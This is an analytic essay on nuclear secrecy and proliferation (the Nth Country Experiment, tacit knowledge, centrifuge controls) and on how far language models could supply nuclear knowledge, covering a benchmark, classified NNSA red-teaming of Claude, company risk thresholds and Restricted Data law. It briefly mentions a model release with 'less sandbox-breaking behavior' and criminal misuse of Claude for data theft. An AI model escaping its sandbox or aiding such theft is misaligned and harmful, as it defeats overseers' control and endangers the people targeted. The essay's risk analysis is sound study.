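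The same division of labour has worked for research on border detectors, but it has a drawback. The stand-ins are much simpler than warheads, and Kowitt and colleagues expect realistic shapes to complicate the measurements. Van Bibber wanted Los Alamos or Livermore to test the MIT method on sophisticated designs, but other countries would then have to take the laboratories' word for the result. Yan and Glaser suggest that governments agree on a "Universal Test Object" that any of them could use to compare rival systems. The object would need to resemble a warhead closely enough to make the comparison useful, and weapon states would have to agree on how close a resemblance to allow.

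## Does keeping nuclear information secret slow anyone down?

Governments accept the burden of information barriers, classification guides and export licences because they assume that people who lack nuclear information will take longer to make a weapon, or will never manage it. Nobody can test this by rerunning history without the secrecy, so the evidence comes from one small American experiment in the 1960s and the records of weapon programmes. Sociologists, physicists and political scientists interpret this evidence differently, but most of them think that secrecy delays a determined state without stopping it, and that written information is seldom what a newcomer finds hardest to get.

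### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how hard it would be for the next one, the "Nth country", to design a bomb without access to secrets. To find out, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. None of the three was familiar with nuclear weapons work.

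According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, the physicists could use only open literature and unclassified computing and technical help, and their bomb had to have a "militarily significant" yield. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them whether they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, because the born secret doctrine applied to whatever they designed.

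The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. In April 1967 Dobson and Selden staged a "hypothetical test" of their design, then spent months briefing officials, including some at the CIA. James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the report, told these audiences that the only unclassified facts were that the designers had used only open sources and that they had succeeded. According to the Archive's summary, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The Department of Energy still withholds most of the rest, even the list of open publications the physicists consulted. That fits the rule on compilation, since a reading list that has already led three people to a bomb design is more useful than its separate titles.

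It is unclear how well the design would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that the released pages contain no evidence that anyone except the designers expected it to perform as planned. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, ran their own calculations with classified computer programs, got different figures, and called the designers' confidence in the yield "unwarranted". But Dobson remembered Frank telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Documents the Archive published in 2025 slightly support the designers, because Frank had edited the full report and was still calling the experiment a success. However, a bomb that gave a fraction of the predicted yield might also have counted as a success.

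The designers were also unusually able. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, saying that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Eby and Germain replied that a real government might care more about quick results. The designers also preferred plutonium to uranium-235 for its economic advantage. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Eby and Germain accepted that advantage in the long run, but doubted that anyone would ask weapon scientists to make decisions about a country's whole economy.

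The experiment had no comparison team working on the same problem with access to the classified files, so nobody knows how much time the secrets would have saved. It shows only that by 1967 secrecy did not prevent three good physicists from producing a plausible design on paper.

Building a weapon also takes much more than a design. The Livermore report assumed that the imaginary country would have explosives plants, workshops and a test bunker, and found that producing plutonium would be the main expense. The plutonium plants would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Wellerstein writes that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with making the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without dying. The student John Aristotle Phillips, who wrote his own bomb paper in 1976, had not made the material or built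 a bomb either.

### Tacit knowledge

Frank himself thought that a few stolen pages would not give another country the bomb, because understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) developed a similar theory, arguing that weapon design depends on skills that exist only in the people who practise them. If those people retired without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention, and in that sense nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses this idea to explain how a state could make disarmament hard to reverse.

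Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mostly historical. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their summary for newspaper readers, they write that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected bomb design to be the easy part once they had the material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

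The Soviet Union then had the chance to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's top priority, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, and its copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project. In the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that their computer programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers.

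*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis, adds an American example. Designers at the Livermore laboratory, which the government opened in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to destroy the tower that held the device. This is better evidence than the Soviet case because Livermore did not have to build a nuclear industry first, but it is imperfect because the new laboratory was deliberately trying materials and methods that Los Alamos had not used.

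#### Objections

The Soviet timetable can't show how much of the delay came from a lack of skill. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviets had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Even the most skilled designers could not have tested a bomb before they had the plutonium.

Every country in these examples also succeeded in the end. Dennis accepts this and calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

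MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Their argument therefore applies best to the refined weapons of the large nuclear powers, and less well to a newcomer that would settle for a crude one.

Finally, skills do not stay tacit for ever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a laboratory method for copying DNA. Each laboratory once depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Precision manufacturing has probably changed in the same direction since 1945, although no one has measured how much of the old skill a modern machine tool replaces.

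The theory does support Part 810's stricter treatment of private advice and training. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers, which it would not have needed to do if documents had been enough.

### Kemp's case against technology controls

The United States was blocking centrifuge sales long before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. In 1954, American occupation authorities stopped a German firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil. The machines were so weak that Brazil would have needed many years to make enough material for a weapon, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

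R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this policy has stopped working. He claims that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials, because ordinary engineering has improved while the requirements have stayed the same. Centrifuge programmes are also hard for other governments to detect.

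Kemp bases his argument on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). He found that access to technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp also cites once-secret American and British government studies. An early study by the contractor Union Carbide, in the National Security Archive collection, estimated that an industrial country such as Germany or Sweden would need about five years to start producing highly enriched uranium with centrifuges.

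Kemp wants to keep the controls. He thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and other routes to weapon material, and that they made things harder for Libya and Iraq, whose institutions were already struggling to run a research programme. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek weapons, such as insecurity and the wish for status.

Kemp's cases show that many countries could build a working centrifuge. A weapon programme also needs large numbers of centrifuges that run together reliably, a bomb design and people to build the bomb, and several of the 14 countries never tried to build a weapon. Governments with no engineers are also less likely to start a centrifuge programme, so the countries that did were not a random sample. Kemp's evidence is therefore strong evidence that centrifuge know-how is no longer scarce, but weaker evidence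 that almost any developing country could succeed.

#### Replies that stress delay and failure

Weapon programmes became slower and less successful as nuclear technology spread, the opposite of what we would expect if technology had been the main obstacle. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* quotes the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapon projects before 1970, all of which succeeded fairly quickly. Of the ten that started later, only three got a bomb.

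In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) attributes this mainly to bad management. Mark Hibbs, reviewing Hymans's book for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), describes his contrast between China and Yugoslavia. Mao pushed hard for the bomb but let a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, run the project without interference, and China tested a device after about half a decade. Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's test in 1974, but they never did.

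The count can't show that management was the whole cause, because later projects also faced more outside obstacles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and international inspections and supplier controls grew after that. Hymans's comparison of individual countries is better evidence than the date.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that stolen technology can even slow a programme down. Khan's stolen drawings were incomplete and inaccurate, and they lacked the reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine to pursue the stolen design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to finish its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple ones themselves. Iran and Libya got the same troublesome design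 from Khan's network, and its distinctive parts made their purchases easier for intelligence agencies to trace.

North Korea is the exception in his account. It chose a better Pakistani design, learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009, and has no doubt enlarged its stockpile as a result. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not speed up its first bomb.

Other specialists put more weight on outside help. At a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event, Matthew Kroenig and David Albright discussed how governments, companies and smuggling networks supply weapon programmes, which rarely get started on their own. Kroenig counted at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. It is hard to tell from such a list whether help causes success, because weak programmes are the most likely to ask for help.

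Kemp and his critics all think that a state's ability to organise research matters more than whether it can obtain a particular drawing. Kemp expects most states that want to organise this research to manage it, while Hymans and Montgomery expect many to bungle it. On either view, secrecy about the basic centrifuge now does little by itself to slow states down. Peter Jenkins, a retired British diplomat, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or to work on motives, and he doubts that one article will settle the argument.

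### Obstacles for states and for small groups

Information is only one of the things a would-be bomb-maker needs, and how much it matters depends on what else they have. The table compares a state with a small group, such as a terrorist organisation.

| Obstacle | A state | A small group |
|---|---|---|
| Written information | Mostly obtainable, with some delay | Obtainable in part, but the group has fewer experts to judge it |
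| Practical skill | Staff can learn over years of failure | Little time, space or money for failure |
| Nuclear material | The largest expense, but a state can produce it | Production is out of reach, so the group must steal or buy it |
| Equipment and industry | Imports or domestic factories | Purchases that may attract attention |
| Organisation | Bad management has ruined several projects | Must stay hidden while recruiting specialists |
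| Political choice | Most capable states stop short | Few groups seem to have tried seriously |

Buying equipment does not give a state the skill to operate it. The Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes the gaps in the early supplier guidelines that let Iraq buy a good deal of equipment. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it still had not solved the problems of making the material for a weapon or designing one.

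Political choice has probably kept more countries from building nuclear weapons than secrecy has. Kemp points out that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and went no further, and thinks most states value their economic and security ties more than a bomb. Montgomery adds that Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany also explored the idea but had no clear enough motive to continue. A civil nuclear industry does not usually lead to weapons either. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that it raises a country's technical capacity but also has political effects that discourage it from building weapons.

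Specialists disagree more about small groups. Selden, one of the Livermore designers, thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated in 2006 that such a project might cost about $5.4 million. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites a sceptic, John Mueller of the Cato Institute, who notes that al-Qaeda reportedly budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

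The Livermore experiment doesn't settle this argument, because its designers were working for an imaginary government. A terrorist group might accept a far smaller explosion than a government would, and so need less skill. It would still need nuclear material. For a group planning to steal and smuggle that material, guard positions and border alarm settings would be more useful secrets than anything about bomb design.

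### What a new source of information could change

A source that finds and explains open literature would save its users the kind of library work Dobson and Selden did. Dobson said this reading greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments they needed. The saving should be larger for ordinary engineers than for physicists as good as these three, who managed without help. The saving would matter most to a state with money, factories and mediocre scientists.

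Such a source could also react to a user's guesses, which a library can't. The Livermore committee insisted on written communication because an expert's reaction conveys information even when the expert reveals no secret. An adviser that could reliably tell users which of their guesses were wrong would give them much of what the committee was trying to withhold. One that often confirmed wrong guesses could slow them down, as Khan's faulty drawings slowed Pakistan.

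A language model would help less with tacit knowledge. It could pass on what experienced people have written down, such as common faults and how to diagnose them, but users would still have to acquire manual skill and judgement through practice. Its advice could not produce nuclear material, replace a missing industry or give a government a reason to want a bomb. It is also unlikely to fix the failures Hymans describes, since a leader who ignores his own scientists may ignore a model too. A model trained only on public documents could not supply the alarm setting at a particular port unless somebody had leaked it.

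Montgomery expects artificial intelligence to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. It might speed up the development of centrifuge parts, but it could also help analysts find where people make them. He bases this expectation on earlier technologies, which governments responded to with tighter controls and better monitoring. But his discussion of AI is mostly about detection, and he says little about how much a system that answers technical questions could help a programme that already has money and material.

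## How much nuclear knowledge can language models supply?

Current language models explain published nuclear science well, but there is little public evidence on whether they could supply anything that governments keep secret. Outsiders can test a model on textbook material, but they would need classified information to check its answers about a centrifuge component or a warhead. People who have that information can't publish what they find.

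A model could supply nuclear information in four ways:

- *Recalling* means repeating a fact or passage from the text the model was trained on.
- *Explaining* means putting published material into terms that suit the user and answering questions about it.
- *Joining* means combining scattered facts into something that no single source contains.
- *Deriving* means working out something new by calculation or reasoning.

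One conversation may involve all four, but the evidence for each is of very different quality.

### Explaining published science

The best public test comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does open research as well as weapons work. In June 2026, *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,239 nuclear engineering questions, all based on one university textbook from the 1970s. Of these, 750 need a yes or no, 206 need a number, and 283 need a word or short phrase. One short-answer question asks what to call nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons (isotopes).

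An earlier benchmark had only 100 questions because experts wrote them all and marked the answers themselves. The Los Alamos team automated part of the work. The numerical questions came from the textbook's exercises. Experts wrote some of the yes-or-no questions, and Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, generated the rest from passages of the book. The team removed unclear questions by hand.

The team counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 15% of the expected value. Another language model judged whether the short answers meant the same as the expected ones. Each model took the test three times, and the table shows its average percentage of correct answers.

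| Model | Yes or no | Numbers | Short answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 80 | 72 | 81 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 80 | 67 | 82 | 78 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B (NVIDIA) | 79 | 74 | 79 | 78 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73 | 67 | 75 | 72 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 76 | 57 | 67 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 72 | 47 | 49 | 62 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 57 | 58 | 71 | 60 |
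| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 38 | 3 | 52 | 35 |

Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so Mistral 7B's 38% probably means it often failed to answer in the required form. The four best models score within one percentage point of each other overall, although they differ in size and come from two companies, so some of their remaining errors may be due to faults in the questions. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that using an older model to generate the questions may have limited the questions' quality. At least some of the numerical questions also required a number without any working, which makes a calculation harder. The scores therefore probably understate what the best models can do, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

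The model with the highest overall score, gpt-oss-120B, is open-weight, so restricting a company's hosted models would not do much to limit access to help with textbook nuclear engineering. This matters little because the same material is available in libraries.

None of this is evidence that a model contains Restricted Data. Every answer is in a published book, and American officials declassified nearly everything about civilian power reactors in the 1950s, so a model could get full marks without containing any secrets. A low score wouldn't rule secrets out, because a model that calculates badly could still repeat a leaked document. The benchmark also leaves out drawings, long design projects and tacit knowledge.

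The evidence for explaining is still the strongest of the four. Short questions don't measure how well a model teaches, but a model that can answer most of a textbook's exercises can probably help a student through the book. The main drawback is that even the best models in the test got about one answer in five wrong, and a beginner would have trouble telling which.

### Recalling secrets

A model can repeat a secret only if the secret was in its training text. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests and risks). The company's web crawler doesn't open password-protected pages.

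Secrets can still get into public text through leaks and officials' mistakes, as with the weapon report Dmitri Rotow found on a library shelf in 1978. But a user who received one from a model would have trouble recognising it, because models sometimes invent plausible technical details and the government, under its "no comment" policy, won't say which details are real.

Only people with access to the secrets can test for this properly, and the US government has done so. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that experts deliberately tried to misuse it, to see whether people could get dangerous nuclear information from it, including help with weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first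 for a leading model. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The company may not know everything the testers found. It says the two sides could not share everything with each other, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

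The reasoning behind the "no comment" policy also applies to test results, because a public all-clear for one model would make silence about the next look like a warning. The silence therefore doesn't show that the testers found something alarming.

The agency and Anthropic later built a classifier that flags worrying nuclear conversations. This suggests both took the risk seriously, but they might have built it as a precaution even if the tests had found no problem.

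It's also unclear how up to date the testing is. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safety. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the order might affect the NNSA's work with the company. In November 2026 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) listed three outside organisations that had tested Anthropic's newest model before release, and the NNSA was not among them. If the classified tests ended with the order, they did not cover the models that people use now.

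For its own testing in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, with backgrounds in industry and government, to question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The specialists first completed a 20-question screening and learned the company's definitions of low, medium, high and critical risk. This kind of exercise records what experts think of a model's answers, but it doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The testers also had no official way to check answers against classified facts.

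There is almost no public evidence on whether language models can recall nuclear secrets. The way developers collect training text gives reason to expect that models contain few, and users would find those few hard to pick out.

### Joining public facts about facilities

Even without leaked information, a language model can combine facts that are already public. The most detailed public discussion of this risk is *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the large AI companies set up to work on safety. In 2025 the forum held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where nuclear security specialists and AI researchers discussed how models might help someone attack the civil nuclear industry.

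The specialists said the two most serious outcomes were the theft of enough nuclear material for a weapon and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. Both require getting into a well-guarded place, or into the computers that control it. Operators make that hard with several independent layers of protection and by guarding the most dangerous material most heavily. They also keep layouts, transport schedules and security arrangements from people who don't need them.

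Language models might help an attacker combine public information about nuclear sites. Civil nuclear operators and regulators have long published a great deal about safety, partly to keep the public's trust. In the past, people often had to request these documents one at a time and piece them together by hand. A model could quickly read thousands of pages and infer something about a site that none of them states. The forum's experts also worried that models could help someone plan an attack or write convincing false messages to a plant's staff.

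The forum concluded that a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting good nuclear material, and that dangerous knowledge matters less. It expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones. It also suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may do more good than testing what models know, because it is hard to find nuclear security knowledge that is harmful apart from a particular target. The forum considers biology and chemistry different in this respect.

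These findings come from expert discussion, not experiments. The forum calls its list of worrying capabilities preliminary, and its update doesn't describe any case in which a model found a real weakness at a nuclear site. A researcher who used a model to find such a weakness would have good reason not to publish it, so a lack of published examples is weak evidence of safety.

The conclusion about material partly reflects the question the forum asked. The participants avoided weapon design because studying it would require highly classified information, and concentrated on theft and sabotage. A group that plans to steal material naturally finds the material hardest to get, but explanations and calculations could be worth more to a state that already has enrichment plants. The forum's member companies stand to gain if responsibility for reducing the risk falls mainly on nuclear operators,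 though the experts' reasoning is sound for thieves and saboteurs.

There is better evidence that models are good at combining published information in general. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete a research task on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model's help.

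Those figures are estimates and opinions, and the quoted results include no comparison group that worked without the model. Even half the reported saving would be considerable, though. The exercise did not involve nuclear facilities, but searching many documents and combining their contents is much the same work in any subject. There is therefore good general evidence that models can combine public facts, but no public test of this on nuclear sites.

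American reviewers can classify a compilation of public facts because it would save a rival the work of assembling them. Language models have greatly reduced that work.

### Deriving something new

Language models can now work out things that specialists hadn't already written down, at least in theoretical physics, though until recently it was reasonable to doubt this. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. One involved a calculation that physicists had abandoned in 2003 because it was too laborious, and the model completed it largely on its own.

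A language model might plausibly help a weapon programme with calculations too long for human patience, since Dobson and Selden produced their design on paper, with strong physics and no access to secret information. But theoretical results are easier to check than engineering ones. Physicists can check a calculation about black holes line by line, while engineers have to make and test a new machine component to find out whether it works. Much of what governments keep secret about enrichment and weapons came from years of such tests, and a model that has never seen the measurements can only estimate them.

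Anthropic studies biological risks far more closely than nuclear ones, and its biology assessments suggest another limit. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The model had few good original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Its successor did somewhat better, but no team's report in the November exercise scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and according to the passages that thezvi quotes, the model still overestimated how new its suggestions were.

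Mistakes that only an expert would catch are a much bigger problem for a small group than for a state, whose scientists could check the model's work. A group without scientists would have to trust it.

Public evidence that models can derive new results is strong for theoretical physics, mixed for biology and missing for nuclear engineering. No published study has asked a model, or people using one, to work out a restricted nuclear fact from open sources. A well-run study of this kind could produce Restricted Data under the born secret doctrine, which helps explain why nobody has published one.

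### How the companies rank nuclear risk

AI companies publish safety policies that define how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection, and they rate new models against those thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI currently put far more effort into biology than into nuclear weapons.

According to Anthropic, its 2025 policy grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together in its thresholds. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapon programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, has weapon thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

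Nuclear weapons could still fall under another threshold in the new policy, for models that dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy and "weapons development". But Anthropic currently tests only for the effect on AI research, because it expects models to be strongest there and finds progress there easiest to measure.

The system cards follow the same pattern. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, although it isn't certain the model can. The summary of the card's risk findings covers those weapons and the dangers of autonomous AI, but includes no separate nuclear finding. Fable 5.2, the public version, blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, and vetted organisations can apply for fuller access in those fields. Help Net Security mentions no equivalent arrangement for nuclear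 engineers.

Anthropic still includes radiological and nuclear threats among the risks it assesses, but nuclear risk has moved from its voluntary policy to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. The voluntary policy gives a general reason for such a split, which is to keep the policy focused on the most central measures.

OpenAI's published ratings show a similar order. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated a new family of models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the higher Critical level in cybersecurity. The November ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. They don't include a nuclear rating.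 OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories it tracks to a list of subjects for further research.

The cybersecurity rating may be a better guide to nuclear danger than a nuclear rating. Sabotage was one of the two outcomes that most worried the Frontier Model Forum's experts, and an attacker could attempt it partly through a plant's computers. Many of the most critical control systems have no connection to outside networks, which limits what a skilled hacker or a capable model can do remotely. But a model that is very good at breaking into computers could also help someone steal a site's security plans.

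Google DeepMind is harder to compare. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, analyses the company's Frontier Safety Framework and eleven other company policies. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, has a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so readers can't tell from it how the company ranks a nuclear threat against a biological one.

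There are good reasons to rank nuclear risk below biological risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the nuclear industry has physical barriers and well-developed security systems that biology and cybersecurity lack. Making a bomb requires material that states count and guard, while someone growing a microbe faces no comparable barrier. But companies can also test for biological risk far more easily, because they can hire biologists and publish what they find. They may rank nuclear risk low, or not at all, partly because it is harder for them to measure.

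### Is the concern premature?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic has worried about the wrong things since its first safety policy. She argues that it focuses on possible future catastrophes and neglects the harm current models can do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors.

Anthropic and the US government set up a top secret programme to test models for nuclear knowledge, though no public evidence shows that a model has ever supplied a nuclear secret. This makes the programme an obvious target for criticism. Anthropic justifies it as a precaution. It argues that models are becoming more capable, that someone should monitor whether they could provide dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company can't judge this alone because the relevant information is so sensitive.

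The precaution is easier to defend for joining and deriving information than for recalling it. The sceptics have the stronger case on recall, because better reasoning doesn't give a model secrets that were missing from its training text. But joining and deriving do improve as models improve, and the models of late 2026 are much better at both than those the NNSA began testing in 2024. Testers who waited for proof that a model had helped a weapon programme would probably learn of it too late.

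Past misuse also supports some of the concern. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and in attempts to write malware, and someone recently used it to steal data from the Mexican government, according to cybersecurity researchers cited on the AI Now Institute's website. These cases fit Khlaaf's point that current models already do harm. They also make the theft of a nuclear site's records a more realistic worry than a chatbot that designs a bomb.

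## Where do current rules fail to fit a language model?

Officials wrote the rules on nuclear information for people who know what they are sharing and with whom. When a hosted chatbot answers a question, nobody at the company has written or read the answer, and the company may know nothing about the user except an email address. No court has applied the nuclear rules to a model's answer, and lawyers disagree about who would be responsible for it.

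### The Atomic Energy Act and a model's answer

The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government may not need a new law. If Restricted Data is secret whoever produces it, it is also secret when a model produces it. A chatbot that gave a user instructions for a nuclear bomb might then be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them from public sources. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's answers, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that the developer would be liable.

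#### Who communicates?

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to an offender who has possession of, access to or control over the data and passes it to another person. Its list of things that may contain the data includes a "model", but Congress meant a physical one. The Department of Energy counts individuals, companies, institutions and governments as persons, but gives no reason to include a computer program.

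That leaves the developer, the user or nobody as the offender. The developer trains the model, runs it and can filter its answers, so it is closer to a publisher than to a telephone company. But a publisher has read the article it prints, and a developer's staff may not have known that the model could produce a passage. In that case the developer has communicated the passage only in a weak sense, which might not be enough for a criminal court. The user is an even less likely offender, because receiving Restricted Data is a crime only for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A user who passes the answer on could commit the same offence as anyone else who communicates Restricted Data.

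#### Reason to believe

Zhang and Henderson cite AI developers' own publications as evidence of their state of mind. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson add that Judge Warren, in the *Progressive* case, inferred the publisher's reason to believe from the danger of the article itself.

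This is the weakest step in the argument. The statute requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and a general warning about future models falls far short of that. Warren was also ruling on an injunction against editors who already knew which passages the government objected to. A developer that ignored a similar notice about a particular answer would be in serious legal trouble, but one that had received no notice would have a good defence. If courts accepted public warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would publish fewer of them.

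Companies that work for the government may be easier to convict, because the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* requires only that they have reason to believe the information is Restricted Data, not that anyone will misuse it. The section is not limited to nuclear contracts, so it may cover a company that sells an agency a chatbot for office work. However, the maximum penalty is a fine, and the offence applies only to knowing disclosure, which should protect a company that doesn't know what its model told someone.

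#### Joined public facts

Zhang and Henderson's claim that an answer assembled from public facts can be Restricted Data rests mainly on *The Progressive*, a preliminary ruling that binds no other court. Their other example, a paper by the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips, is doubtful because the government may never have formally classified it.

The hypothetical answer also contains bomb instructions, which makes the case look easier than it usually would be. Most nuclear questions that people ask a chatbot concern power stations, medicine or physics, where officials have already declassified nearly everything. The Department's rules also exempt new information in a declassified field if it has spread widely in the open literature. The doctrine is therefore a plausible basis for acting against a model that explains how to build a weapon, but a poor one for acting on most other answers.

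#### The weights

Zhang and Henderson go further for open-weight models, suggesting that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights themselves, or at least the particular ones responsible, may be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the secrets. If the developer can stop a model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only its answers would be Restricted Data. The Department's definitions give some support to the idea that weights could qualify, since they define classified matter to include anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information.

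The distinction between open and hosted models is hard to find in the law, however. Restricted Data is classified even if its holder never shares it. If weights can contain Restricted Data at all, they contain it on the developer's own servers too, and the company is storing classified matter without a clearance. Nor could anyone mark off the classified part, because training spreads what a model learns across many weights. The distinction is more useful for deciding what officials should worry about, since a developer can change a hosted model but can't recall an open one.

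#### State law

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons their models helped create. Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have overridden the nuclear part anyway, because the Atomic Energy Act already regulates nuclear information and has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law.

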